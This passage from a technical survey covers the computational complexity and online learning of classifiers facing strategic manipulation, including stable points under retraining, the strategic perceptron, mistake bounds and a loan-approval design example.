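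A designer might try to bring ρ below 1 by adding a penalty that increases the curvature of the loss. Suppose publishing a forecast θ makes the outcome 1 + 1.5θ. The stable forecast is −2, which comes true, but retraining moves away from it. If the designer adds a penalty of θ²/2, each round's forecast is half what it would have been without the penalty, and retraining converges to 2. The outcome is then 4, so the forecast is stable for the penalized problem but not for the original one.

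Some methods still work at ρ = 1 or slightly above. When retraining never increases the distance between two models, the retrained model is at least as close to every stable point as the model before it. In the example that alternates between 3 and −3, retraining from 3 gives −3, so no stable point can be above 0. With many parameters, each round likewise rules out stable points on one side of a plane. The designer can therefore use the ellipsoid method, whose running time doesn't grow without bound as ρ approaches 1.

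A simpler method called Halpern iteration mixes each retrained model with the initial model, giving the initial model less weight each time. In the same example, it produces 3, 0, 1, 0, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0. The number of rounds needed to reach a tolerance of ε is proportional to 1/ε.

If ρ is slightly above 1, the planes may cut off a stable point. Anagnostides and colleagues instead use an ellipsoid-based algorithm that produces a probability distribution over models, and they take its average. The extra error depends on how much retraining can stretch distances, so the method works only when ρ exceeds 1 by a very small amount. A 2025 algorithm by Jelena Diakonikolas allows a larger ρ but takes longer when ε is small.

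| ρ | Finding an ε-stable model |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Retraining works, in a number of rounds that grows as 1/(1 − ρ) |
| Exactly 1 | Retraining can cycle, but the ellipsoid method is polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |
| Up to 1 + order ε⁴ | The averaging method is polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |
| Up to 1 + order ε | Diakonikolas's method is polynomial in 1/ε |
| Up to 1 + ε/0.0147 | PPAD-hard |

The last two rows both allow an excess of order ε and differ by a factor that doesn't depend on ε. However, the excess that Diakonikolas's method allows also shrinks as the set of permitted models gets wider, and a cube gets wider as d grows.

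### How many rounds of retraining any method needs

Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound that doesn't assume PPAD problems are hard. In each query, the designer picks a model and learns what retraining on its data would produce. Even for a constant ε and ρ at most 1 + O(ε), any algorithm needs 2^Ω(d) queries, which is exponential in the number of parameters d.

The proof embeds a hard fixed-point problem in the retraining step. Let T be a continuous map from the set of permitted models to itself, and let deploying θ produce data at (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ). Retraining then returns that same point, so a query reveals only T(θ), and a stable model is a fixed point of T. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that finding a fixed point, even approximately, can take exponentially many evaluations of T. In the maps they construct, the fixed point is at the end of a long, winding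 path, and evaluating T elsewhere reveals almost nothing about where the path ends.

Like the lower bound on projection-oracle calls, this bound would hold even if P equaled NP. It applies only to a designer who learns about the population through these queries, each of which may require waiting for a whole population to react. A designer who knows the agents' true features and costs can predict their responses without deploying anything.

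### How far a stable point can be from the optimum

Retraining may converge quickly to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2KL/α of every optimum, where K limits how fast the loss changes as the data change. But this bound can be larger than the diameter of the set of permitted models.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs problems in which the only stable point is the worst possible model. Suppose θ can be anything from −10 to 10, deploying it puts the data at z = 0.8θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Here ρ is 0.8, and each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so the model converges to 0. But the loss of a model on the data it produces is θ²/2 − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ², which is −30 at θ = 10 and 0 at the stable point. A designer who starts at 10 gets a worse model each round, although each retrained model is the best one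 for the data available at the time.

Miller and colleagues also identify cases in which the designer can find the optimum itself. Their main condition is that the data produced by a blend of two models gives no higher a loss than the same blend of the two models' data. Under this condition, the loss that accounts for the response is convex if ρ is at most ½, and standard methods can minimize it in polynomial time. In the example, this loss is (½ − L)θ², which is convex exactly when L is at most ½. When L is between ½ and 1, retraining still converges, but the optimum is no longer guaranteed to be easy to find.

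### Stable points in strategic classification

The PPAD result allows the data to depend on the model through any affine function. Agents who must exert effort to change their features respond in more restricted ways, so the result doesn't show that stable points of the original strategic classification game are hard to find.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove PPAD-hardness for a version in which the designer also sets the costs, for example by choosing which changes to audit or punish. They start from a two-player game in which every payoff is 0 or 1. Each column of the payoff table becomes a classifier with its own cost function, and each row becomes a point to which the whole population can move. The classifiers' labels for these points reproduce the column player's payoffs, and the costs reproduce the row player's, on a scale so large that being accepted hardly matters by comparison.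 A stable point is then a Nash equilibrium in which both sides may randomize, and it gives a nearly exact equilibrium of the original game.

The construction depends on costs that change with the classifier and on agents who must all move to the same point. Without these features, the complexity of finding a stable point is unknown, and Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that the problem may be easier.

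In the original game, a stable classifier may have to be randomized. Suppose 60% of agents are unqualified and have profile A, 40% are qualified and have profile B, and moving from A to B costs 0.8 when acceptance is worth 1. If the designer accepts only B, everyone presents B, and most of them are unqualified, so retraining leads the designer to reject B. Everyone then presents their true profile, so retraining leads the designer to accept B again, and no deterministic classifier is stable.

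At the stable point, the designer accepts B with probability 0.8 and two thirds of the unqualified agents move there. The agents are then indifferent about moving, and the designer is indifferent about accepting B because half of those who present it are qualified. Accuracy is 60%, no better than rejecting everyone. But if the designer commits to accepting B with probability 0.79, nobody at A gains by moving, and accuracy is 91.6%. The commitment isn't stable, because once everyone presents their true profile, a retrained classifier would accept B every time.

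### Local search over labels

Instead of retraining, a designer who knows the population and the costs can start with any classifier, change a few labels, and keep the change if accuracy after gaming improves. The search ends at a local optimum, a classifier that no permitted change improves. Problems of this kind, where one can quickly check whether a solution has a better neighbor, belong to the class PLS (polynomial local search). A local optimum always exists, but the search may take exponentially many steps to reach one.

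One of the hardest problems in PLS is local max-cut. Each friendship in a social network has a weight, and the task is to split the people into two groups so that no single person can increase the total weight of friendships between the groups by switching sides. Anagnostides and colleagues translate this into strategic classification. The budget is 1, and points are 0.8 apart if they are within reach of each other and 1.2 apart otherwise.

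| Point | Label | Weight | Within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each person | − | Total weight of the person's friendships | Points for those friendships |
| One for each friendship of weight w | + | 2w | Points for both friends, and the guard |
| A guard for each friendship | − | 2w + 1 | The friendship's point |

The guards discourage the designer from accepting friendships directly. Accepting a friendship's own point or its guard's point lets in both the friendship and the guard, and the guard weighs more. The designer can let in friendships without their guards by accepting people's points, which friendships can reach and guards can't.

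Suppose the designer accepts only people's points, and each person's weight is divided among their friendships so that each friend's share in a friendship of weight 2w is w. If the designer accepts neither friend's point, the designer is right about both friends' shares but wrong about the friendship, for a total of 2w. If the designer accepts both, the designer is right about the friendship but wrong about both friends, again for a total of 2w. If the designer accepts exactly one, the designer is right about the friendship and one friend, for a total of 3w. Accuracy therefore rises with the total weight of friendships between accepted and rejected people, which is the quantity that max-cut maximizes. This construction gives another proof that finding the global optimum is NP-hard.

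For example, suppose the friendship between A and B has weight 3, the one between B and C has weight 2, and the one between A and C has weight 1. The population has a total weight of 39. Rejecting everyone correctly classifies 27 of that weight, and accepting only B's point correctly classifies 32, the most possible.

Anagnostides and colleagues state that finding a local optimum is PLS-hard when the designer changes one label at a time, even if the cost is a metric. This is false as stated, because such a local optimum is easy to find when costs are symmetric. The designer accepts every point that has another point within reach and labels isolated points correctly. Rejecting an accepted point then changes nothing, because its agent moves to another accepted point within reach. In the example with three people, this classifier accepts everyone and is right about only 12 of the 39.

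The reduction does work if the designer may change one or two labels at a time. If the classifier accepts a friendship's point, its guard's point or both, rejecting both always improves accuracy, since it keeps out the guard and loses at most the friendship. Every local optimum therefore accepts only people's points and gives a solution to local max-cut, so finding a local optimum under these changes is PLS-hard.

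This is a worst-case result that depends on weights with many digits. In a sample of m agents with equal weight, every improvement classifies at least one more agent correctly, so the search ends after at most m steps. With 5,600 agents, each step compares about 16 million ways to change one or two of their labels, which is feasible if computing the agents' responses is fast.

The resulting classifier can still be very inaccurate. Suppose 100 agents can all reach one another's points and 99 of them are unqualified. Accepting everyone classifies only one agent correctly, while rejecting everyone classifies 99 correctly. A designer who accepts everyone would have to change all 100 labels at once to see any improvement, because everyone can move to any point that is still accepted.

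## Learning online and with unknown manipulation costs

A designer who retrains in rounds sees only the features that agents chose in response to the last classifier. An online designer faces the same problem with each agent. In each round, the designer publishes a classifier, an agent presents features, and the designer accepts or rejects the agent and then learns its true label. Agents may arrive in any order, and the designer wants to limit total mistakes.

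If agents come from a fixed distribution, the designer can collect true features by accepting everyone for a while, since nobody then has a reason to manipulate their features. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* points out that the sample bounds are then the same as if the designer had seen the true features all along. Strategic ERM on the sample is also as computationally easy or hard as before. An online designer can't rely on this method, because accepting everyone causes mistakes and later agents may be nothing like earlier ones.

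### The strategic perceptron

The perceptron is the classic online method for learning linear classifiers. It keeps a weight vector w, starting at zero, and accepts an agent with features x when w·x ≥ 0. After wrongly rejecting an agent, it adds the agent's features to w, and after wrongly accepting one, it subtracts them. Suppose some vector w* satisfies w*·x ≥ 1 for every qualified agent and w*·x ≤ −1 for every unqualified agent. Then every agent is at least γ = 1/‖w*‖ from the boundary w*·x = 0, and γ is called the margin. If agents don't manipulate their features, the perceptron makes at most R²/γ² mistakes, where R is the length of the longest feature vector.

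*The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) shows that gaming can cause the perceptron to make infinitely many mistakes. In its example, a qualified agent is at B = (0, −1) and unqualified agents are at A = (−1, 0) and C = (−0.5, −1). Each can move a distance of up to 0.5. The perceptron first wrongly accepts A, so w becomes (1, 0). It then correctly accepts B, but C moves to (0, −1) and is wrongly accepted. Subtracting those features changes w to (1, 1), which puts B too far below the boundary to reach it. The perceptron wrongly rejects B and adds its features, which returns w to (1, 0). If B and C keep arriving in turn, this repeats forever, because C presents exactly B's features and each correction for one agent undoes the correction for the other.

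The strategic perceptron makes two changes. If agents can move a distance of up to α, it accepts only features with w·x/‖w‖ ≥ α, so the cutoff is higher by the most that agents can gain. In the example, this is enough to classify all three agents correctly after the first mistake. (B is exactly 0.5 from the new cutoff, and agents in this model move when they are indifferent.)

The other change concerns unqualified agents who present features exactly at the cutoff. The designer knows only that such an agent moved a distance between 0 and α. The strategic perceptron assumes the full distance and subtracts the point α further back. It uses all other features as presented, because agents who move always stop at the cutoff.

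The proof that this works follows two quantities, w·w* and ‖w‖².

- Each mistake raises w·w* by at least 1. For an unqualified agent at the cutoff, the assumed starting point is at least as far back as the true one. Moving back along w can't raise an agent's total under w* as long as w·w* ≥ 0, and every update preserves that condition.
- Each mistake raises ‖w‖² by at most (R + α)². An agent whose true features are between 0 and α on the designer's scale can reach the cutoff, so nobody presents features strictly between them. A wrongly rejected agent therefore has w·x ≤ 0, and adding its features can't lengthen w by more than this.

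After M mistakes, w·w* is at least M and ‖w‖ is at most (R + α)√M. Since w·w* can't exceed ‖w‖·‖w*‖, M is at most (R + α)²/γ². With d features, the designer needs only about d computational steps per agent. Ahmadi and colleagues assume α is at most R, so gaming raises the bound at most fourfold.

The next table gives their bounds for several settings, with values for R = 1, α = 0.5, γ = 0.1 and ten features. In every version, the number of steps per agent is proportional to d.

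| Setting | Most mistakes possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No gaming | R²/γ² | 100 |
| Straight-line cost | (R + α)²/γ² | 225 |
| Separate price for each feature | (1 + (d + 1)(R + α)²)/γ² | 2,575 |
| Straight-line cost, boundary not through the origin | 16R(2R + α)²/γ³ | 100,000 |

When each feature has its own manipulation cost, agents change the feature that raises their score most per unit of cost, which may not have a positive weight in w*. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore assume that a higher value of any feature never makes an agent less qualified. The designer sets negative weights to zero and slightly changes one weight to break ties, so that all agents change the same feature.

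A boundary that misses the origin is harder to handle when agents game the classifier. Without gaming, a designer can give every agent an extra feature equal to 1 and learn a weight for it. With gaming, the proof fails because agents can't change that feature, so they no longer move in the direction of the full weight vector. The designer instead finds one qualified and one unqualified agent who haven't moved, and tries points on the line between them as the origin until one works.

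### When the designer doesn't know how far agents can move

A designer who commits to one classifier under a wrong estimate of the costs cannot correct it, but an online designer can learn from the agents' behavior. If the designer's guess for α is too high, some agents who could reach the cutoff according to the guess will stay where they are. So if the designer sees an agent between 0 and the cutoff, the guess must be too high. If the guess is too low by more than γ/2, the number of mistakes may exceed the theoretical limit for a good guess, and the designer then knows to raise it. A wrong guess that produces neither signal does little harm, because the number of mistakes stays within that limit.

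Ahmadi and colleagues use these signals in a binary search over guesses that are γ/2 apart. In the example there are 20 guesses, so the search tries at most five, making at most about 1,700 mistakes on each. The total number of mistakes is of order (R/γ)² log(R/γ). The designer doesn't need to know γ and can start with a large value, halving it whenever there are too many mistakes. The search also works when agents' values of α differ from one another by at most γ/2. When each feature has its own manipulation cost, the method works only if agents can change just one feature and the designer knows which one, because otherwise the designer can't tell which feature they changed.

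### Endless manipulation without mistakes

A bound on mistakes doesn't limit how often agents manipulate. Suppose there is a single feature, α is 0.5, and an unqualified agent at −1 arrives first. The strategic perceptron wrongly accepts it and sets w = 1, so the cutoff is 0.5. A qualified agent at 0.3 must then move to 0.5 each time it arrives. The designer makes no more mistakes, so w never changes. A cutoff of 0 would have accepted the agent at 0.3 without manipulation and still rejected the one at −1.

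Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, prove that the strategic perceptron can cause infinitely many manipulations and fail to approach the classifier with the largest margin. This contradicts Podimata's survey, which describes it as converging to such a classifier. Shen and colleagues give two algorithms that, under certain conditions, limit both mistakes and manipulations and almost surely find the largest-margin classifier for the true features when agents come from a suitable distribution. The first algorithm solves an optimization problem in each round, and the problem grows as agents arrive. The second instead makes a single update that takes little computation. On lending-platform and synthetic data, the first generally had the fewest mistakes and manipulations, and the second often beat the strategic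 perceptron.

### Fewer labels and a little noise

The strategic perceptron receives every agent's true label and assumes that a linear classifier can get all of them right. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) relaxes both assumptions. The designer chooses which labels to request, which matters when an expert must review an application to find its label. But the paper also assumes that true features are spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1, that the best boundary passes through the origin, and that the designer knows the cost of moving.

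The algorithm raises the cutoff as before but requests labels only for rejected agents in a narrow band of directions on the rejected side. The band narrows as the classifier improves. Rejected agents never move, so the designer sees their true features. The designer can ignore accepted agents because the ball is symmetric and every informative point on the accepted side has a mirror image on the rejected side. When a rejected agent turns out to be qualified, the designer rescales its features to length 1 and replaces w with w − 2(w·x)x, which reflects w toward the agent and keeps its length at 1. The paper prints a plus sign, which would turn w away from the agent.

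Let L = ln d + ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε). With probability at least 1 − δ, the final classifier disagrees with the best linear one on at most a fraction ε of agents. The following numbers are for δ = 0.05 and ten features, and each omits a constant factor.

| Quantity | Order | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels requested | d·L·ln(1/ε) | 190 | 310 |
| Agents seen | d·L²·ln(1/ε)/ε | 25,000 | 215,000 |
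| Mistakes beyond the best classifier's | d·L²·ln(1/ε) | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Running time | d²·L²·ln(1/ε)/ε | 250,000 | 2.1 million |

A fivefold improvement in accuracy therefore requires far more agents but not many more labels. The algorithm tolerates little noise. The best linear classifier must misclassify at most a fraction of order ε/L of the agents, which is about 0.8% for ε = 0.05, again times a constant. If it is wrong about one agent in ten, the guarantee is of no use. Balcan and Beyhaghi show that features needn't be exactly uniform, as long as the density of agents varies by at most a constant factor between directions.

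### When no linear classifier is close to perfect

With more errors, the designer can aim for low Stackelberg regret. This is the number of mistakes the designer makes beyond those the best fixed classifier would have made if agents had responded to it. The more usual measure, external regret, compares the designer with the best fixed classifier on the features that agents actually presented. Podimata reports that these goals can conflict. In some settings, every algorithm with low external regret has Stackelberg regret that grows in proportion to the number of agents, and vice versa. The difference between the two measures resembles the one between stable points and the strategic optimum.

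GRINDER, an algorithm by Chen, Liu and Podimata, aims for low Stackelberg regret. It assumes only that agents move no farther than a known distance, not that they best-respond. Suppose that distance is 1 and an agent presents a score of 6. Its true score is between 5 and 7, so under any other classifier it would have presented a score between 4 and 8. The designer therefore knows that a threshold of 3 would have accepted this agent and a threshold of 9 would have rejected it. For most thresholds between 4 and 8, the designer can't tell. (The survey states the condition as a limit on the distance between the agent's two responses, but that limit always holds. What matters is that the other classifier's boundary is far enough from the presented features.)

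GRINDER uses these inferences to divide the space of classifiers into ever smaller pieces. Its regret depends on the sequence of agents. Ahmadi and colleagues note that this regret can be arbitrarily high when the presented features of the two groups overlap, even if a linear classifier separates their true features. The analysis also assumes an oracle that supplies extra information about the structure of the true features. Podimata writes that the method gives up efficiency to gain generality. If each agent adds a straight cut through a space of d weights, T agents can produce on the order of Tᵈ pieces, so tracking them is feasible only when there are few features.

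Dong and co-authors were the first to study strategic classification online, and they get an efficient method by changing the agents' objective. In their model of learning from "revealed preferences", agents maximize their score minus the cost, as in the common simplification for non-linear classifiers, so their responses change smoothly with the classifier. Under certain conditions on the cost, the designer's loss after gaming is a convex function of w. Standard methods then need only a simple update per agent, and the regret grows more slowly than the number of agents.

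Whether the learner's loss is convex can depend on which agents game. Suppose agents maximize w·z minus a quadratic cost of ‖z − x‖²/2. Each agent then moves by exactly w, which raises its score by ‖w‖². The hinge loss is max(0, 1 + w·x + ‖w‖²) for an unqualified agent, which is convex, and max(0, 1 − w·x − ‖w‖²) for a qualified one, which isn't. With one feature and x = 0, the qualified agent's loss is 0 at w = −1 and w = 1 but 1 at the midpoint, w = 0. The problem is therefore convex if only unqualified agents game, and Podimata reports that Dong and co-authors get better bounds under that assumption. Their approach doesn't extend to agents who care only about being accepted, whose responses are abrupt.

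### Voting over a list of classifiers

All these methods rely on the geometry of linear classifiers. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) consider an arbitrary finite list H of classifiers and a known reach graph in which each agent can move to at most k other points. They first assume that some classifier in H makes no mistakes.

Without gaming, the halving algorithm solves this problem. It accepts a point if most of the remaining classifiers do, and after each mistake it removes the ones that were wrong, which are at least half of those remaining. It therefore makes at most log₂|H| mistakes.

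When agents can game the classifier, the halving algorithm can be wrong every time. Suppose the reach graph is a star with a center and k outer points, and classifier i in H accepts only outer point i. Most classifiers reject each point, so the algorithm rejects everyone. If a qualified agent arrives at the center, every classifier in H would have been right about this agent, who would have moved to the outer point that classifier accepts. The designer therefore makes a mistake but can't remove any classifier, and repeats the mistake when the next such agent arrives.

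Counting the classifiers' votes after the agent has gamed them doesn't help, because every classifier in H ends up accepting an agent at the center. The designer therefore accepts the center point, and unqualified agents at the outer points move there. The designer sees only the center, so can't tell which classifier to remove.

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang solve the problem by lowering the threshold for acceptance. Their designer accepts a point if at least 1/(k + 2) of the remaining classifiers accept it. If the designer accepts an unqualified agent, it removes every classifier that accepts the point the agent presented. If the designer wrongly rejects a qualified agent, the agent hasn't moved, and fewer than 1/(k + 2) of the remaining classifiers accept each of the k + 1 points it could have presented. More than 1/(k + 2) of them therefore reject all of these points, and the designer removes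 those classifiers. Each mistake removes at least 1/(k + 2) of the remaining classifiers, so the designer makes at most (k + 2) ln|H| mistakes. With k = 10 and 1,000 classifiers, the limit is 82 mistakes, compared with 9 for the halving algorithm without gaming.

Voting can make few mistakes and still take far too long to run, because the designer has to count the votes of every remaining classifier. The earlier example with ten features has about 10³⁴ labelings. With k = 10, a vote over them makes at most about 940 mistakes, but counting that many votes is infeasible.

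A deterministic designer cannot avoid the factor of k, even when computation is easy. In the star, an adversary who sees the published classifier can always find an agent it misclassifies. If the classifier accepts the center or an outer point, the adversary sends an unqualified agent who starts at an outer point and can get accepted. If it accepts nothing, the adversary sends a qualified agent from the center, who is rejected. Each mistake rules out at most one classifier, so the designer makes at least k − 1 mistakes, although H contains only k classifiers.

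If no classifier in H is perfect, the designer can reduce the weight of classifiers that were wrong instead of removing them. The number of mistakes is then at most e(k + 2)(ln|H| + OPT), where OPT is the number of mistakes made by the best classifier in H. For k = 10, this bound allows more than 30 times OPT mistakes, and no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than 10 times OPT.

### Why it helps to show agents the random choice

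A designer who picks the classifier at random can avoid the factor of k, but only if agents see which classifier was picked before they move. Suppose the designer in the star chooses one outer point at random and accepts only that one. An adversary who must choose an agent before the draw has only a 1 in k chance of sending an unqualified agent from the accepted point. A qualified agent at the center sees the draw and moves to the accepted point. But if agents must move before the draw, the one at the center has to guess, and the designer usually rejects it. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang prove that in this case, randomness improves the worst-case factor of k by at most a constant.

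(Geary and Gouk's designer, who flipped a coin after agents had moved, did gain accuracy on three data sets. That doesn't conflict with this result, which concerns the worst possible sequence of agents.)

The main randomized algorithm divides the T agents into blocks. In one randomly chosen round per block, it accepts everyone, sees that agent's true features, and uses them to score every classifier in H. In the other rounds, it draws a classifier from H, favoring those with good scores. If the adversary fixes the sequence in advance, the regret is of order T^(2/3)(ln|H|)^(1/3), with no dependence on k. For a million agents and 1,000 classifiers, this is a regret of about 19,000 mistakes, or 2% of agents, times a constant. The algorithm still has to score all of H once per block, so it is no more practical when H is large.

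Ahmadi, Blum and Yang also use occasional rounds of accepting everyone to extend the strategic perceptron to data that no linear classifier separates. The number of mistakes then depends on the hinge loss on the true features, plus a term of order √T.

### Infinite classes and unknown graphs

For infinite classes, the Littlestone dimension replaces ln|H|. It is the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case when agents don't game the classifier and some classifier in the class is perfect. Thresholds on T ordered points have a Littlestone dimension of log₂T, rounded down, because an adversary can keep presenting the middle point of the remaining range. The Littlestone dimension of thresholds on the whole line is therefore infinite, although their VC dimension is 1. The strategic perceptron has a finite mistake bound only because it assumes a margin.

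*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* shows how to turn any ordinary online learner into a strategic one when the reach graph is known. The designer keeps many weighted copies of the learner and accepts a point if copies with at least 1/(2(k + 1)) of the total weight accept it. After wrongly accepting an agent, the designer corrects the copies that accepted the presented point and halves their weights. After wrongly rejecting an agent, the designer knows that the right classifier accepts some point within the agent's reach, but not which one. The designer therefore splits each copy that rejected all these points into up to k + 1 new copies and trains each one to accept a different point.

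If the ordinary learner makes at most M mistakes, the learner facing strategic agents makes on the order of M·k·log k. The smallest possible M is the Littlestone dimension, and for some classes of dimension M, every deterministic learner facing strategic agents makes at least M(k − 1) mistakes. Seeing each agent's true features before publishing the classifier reduces the factor by which gaming increases mistakes from about k to log k.

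The paper calls this conversion efficient, but the number of copies can be large. Even if the designer discards every copy that has made more than M mistakes, up to (k + 1)^M may remain, which is about 26 billion for k = 10 and M = 10. To get the smallest possible M, each copy must also run Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm, which repeatedly computes Littlestone dimensions. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025) note in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls in Online and Transductive Online Learning* that even approximating this dimension within a constant factor is intractable, and that for some classes no program can carry out the algorithm.

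The designer may not know the reach graph either. Suppose it has a finite list G of possible graphs, one of which is correct, and sees each agent's true features before publishing a classifier and the presented features afterward. It can then estimate where the agent can move by majority vote over the graphs. This adds only about log|G| mistakes, but the designer has to go through the whole list. If the designer instead sees both sets of features only after publishing, there are lists of n graphs and n classifiers for which every deterministic method makes at least n − 1 mistakes.

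When agents come from a fixed distribution, the designer can find the graph by experiment. For each agent, it publishes a classifier that accepts every point except the agent's own. The agent then moves to a random point within its reach, which reveals one arrow of the graph. Afterward, the designer looks for a graph and a classifier that together fit all the data. Many graphs may fit, because extra arrows never contradict an observed move, so the designer chooses the pair whose graph gives the sampled agents the fewest possible moves. For a class with VC dimension d, the number of agents needed is of order

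(d·log(kd)·log(1/ε) + log|G|·(k + log(1/ε)) + k·log(1/δ))/ε.

With d = 11, k = 10, 1,000 graphs and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 5,500 agents, times a constant. But the bound assumes that the designer can find the best pair. A designer with an oracle for strategic ERM can do this with one call per graph. Without an oracle, the search for each of the 1,000 graphs may be NP-hard.

### When an ERM oracle isn't enough

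When agents come from a fixed distribution, a designer can find a good classifier by calling an ERM oracle once on a large enough sample. Attias and colleagues prove that such an oracle is much less useful online, even without gaming. Their designer knows the Littlestone dimension D of the class but can learn about its classifiers only by giving the oracle labeled samples and seeing which classifier it returns. For some classes, any designer who makes a finite number of calls can expect on the order of 2^D mistakes, while one who knew the class would make at most D.

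The proof uses 2^D agents whose labels follow a threshold rule. Their features lie in nested regions, each defined by one more secret random number than the last. The designer can't ask the oracle about a region before an agent from it arrives, because any finite number of guesses would almost certainly miss the secret number. The oracle's answers therefore contain no information about the next agent, and the designer can do no better than guess the label at random. For D = 10, that means about 512 mistakes instead of 10.

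A population in which nobody can move is a special case of the strategic problem, so the bound also applies to a designer with an oracle for strategic ERM. This means that even a fast method for strategic ERM would not give a general online method that makes few mistakes. The bound doesn't apply to designers who know more about the class. The strategic perceptron, for example, uses the formula for linear classifiers and never calls an oracle.

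Knowing in advance which agents will arrive also helps. Suppose agents don't game their features, and the designer sees the features of all T agents at the start, then predicts their labels one at a time. Attias and colleagues show that this designer can match one who knows the class, using only an oracle that checks whether some classifier in the class fits a given set of labels. This takes on the order of T^(v+1) oracle calls, where v is the VC dimension of the class. For 1,000 agents and a VC dimension of 2, that is about a billion calls.

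## Choosing a tractable design for deployment

Suppose a lender is about to publish a linear rule for approving loans. It has about 12,000 past applications, each with 11 features that applicants can change and a record of whether the borrower repaid. *Stochastic Non-Smooth Non-Convex Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2026) fits a linear classifier to real credit data of this size (12,272 training records and 1,000 test records). Whether the lender can find a good rule in reasonable time depends mostly on what it assumes about its applicants.

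### The lender's choices

If all applicants want the loan equally and face the same distance-like cost, the lender can fit an ordinary linear classifier to its unaltered records and raise the cutoff by the most that applicants can add to their scores through gaming, so learning is no harder computationally than it would be without gaming. If the cost is separable, the threshold algorithm has to choose only one number.

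A business close to bankruptcy will probably go to more trouble for a loan than a household comparing interest rates. If some applicants who would repay want the loan more than some who would default, fitting a linear rule is NP-hard when the cost of changing features is straight-line distance. The problem is easier if each feature has its own unit cost and the total cost is the sum across features. Applicants then gain most by changing the feature with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost. The lender can try each feature in that role, with a positive and then a negative weight, and scale the rule so that the ratio is 1. The remaining conditions are linear. With 11 features there are 22 cases, so solving 22 linear programs finds a rule that makes no errors on the sample, if one exists. If none does, each case becomes a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every record.

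Costs may also differ between groups of applicants, which can make it NP-hard to fit one rule for everyone. The lender can avoid this by setting a separate cutoff for each group, if it can verify each applicant's group and is allowed to treat groups differently.

With only eleven features, a sample of 12,272 records is large enough to be informative. The usual bound on the sampling error is a constant times about 3.5 percentage points.

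A neural network might predict repayment better, but the lender could no longer be sure how accurate it would be once applicants gamed it. The Lagrangian method of Geary and colleagues gives estimates but usually no guarantee. The lender could also announce only part of the rule, but applicants who share their results can undo the advantage of doing so.

If the lender can revise its rule often, it can learn from applicants' behavior how far they can move, as the strategic perceptron does. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) points out that such repeated revision is often impractical or unethical, for example in financial regulation or school testing. A designer who must get the rule right the first time has to make some assumption about costs.

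### When the convenient cost function is wrong

The main danger is choosing a cost function because it makes the problem easy. Hardt and colleagues tested their threshold algorithm with deliberately wrong costs on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site that recommends places. They kept 15 of the 60 features and assigned each a rough cost of changing it. Gaining followers and removing web links each had a high cost of 1 per unit, the latter because a spam message loses its purpose without its link. Adding words had a low cost of 0.1.

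The algorithm's cost function was wrong in two respects. Simulated spammers responded to a mixture of a linear cost and squared straight-line distance, but the algorithm ignored the distance. Its linear cost also used coefficients that Hardt and colleagues had distorted with random noise, which in one test rotated the coefficient vector by about 23 degrees. The algorithm still beat a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier trained without regard to gaming, even when spammers gamed only a little.

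The squared distance may have helped here. If the true cost were exactly linear, any error in the direction of the prices would let spammers raise their published score without limit at no cost, by offsetting increases in some features with decreases in others. Suppose the prices are off by 23 degrees and the designer expects spammers to gain at most 1 point. They can actually gain about 1.4 points if squared distance makes up a tenth of the true cost, and 3.9 if it makes up a hundredth.

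*Strategic Classification Made Practical* reports a rerun of the experiment with less favorable results. An ordinary classifier was 81% accurate without gaming and about 54% accurate with it. The threshold algorithm reached about 69% when the true cost was almost linear, but its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, as squared distance made up more of the cost. Gradient-based strategic ERM reached about 80%, but it was given the true cost function.

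Hardt and colleagues also tried mixing the SVM's weights into the assumed costs of changing each feature, which improved accuracy over a range of gaming levels. Using the SVM's weights alone is equivalent to keeping the SVM and raising its cutoff. A lender unsure of these costs could start with that approach, because the weights would reflect what predicts repayment and the assumed cost would determine only how far to raise the cutoff.

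Real applicants' behavior may not fit any of these cost functions. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that people's manipulation differs substantially from what the rational model predicts.

### How much a small error can cost

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that any error in the assumed relative costs of changing features, however small, can leave a classifier no better than chance. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are qualified and score 6.1, the other half are unqualified and score 5.9, and everyone can add 2 points by gaming. A cutoff of 8 classifies everyone correctly. If the lender thinks applicants can add only 1.5 points, it will publish a cutoff of about 7.5 and accept everyone. If it thinks they can add 2.5, it will publish a cutoff of about 8.5 and reject everyone. Overestimating gaming is therefore also risky, because qualified applicants have to reach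 the higher cutoff too.

The theorem depends on choosing a population whose gap is narrower than the error. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and applicants are qualified at 6, either of the same two mistakes lowers accuracy by only 5 percentage points. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also analyze two bell-shaped groups of equal size. If each group's average is 2 standard deviations from the midpoint, the best classifier is 97.7% accurate. An error of 0.2 standard deviations in estimating how far applicants can move then lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, but an error of 1 lowers it by 5.7 and an error of 2 by about 23.

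A small error in the assumed cost of changing a feature distorts a lender's predictions most when that cost is low. With a budget of 2, an applicant can add 40 points to a feature that costs 0.05 per point, but a lender who assumes a cost of 0.1 will expect only 20. For a feature that costs 1 per point, the same error of 0.05 changes the expected increase by only about a tenth of a point.

### Preparing for a range of costs

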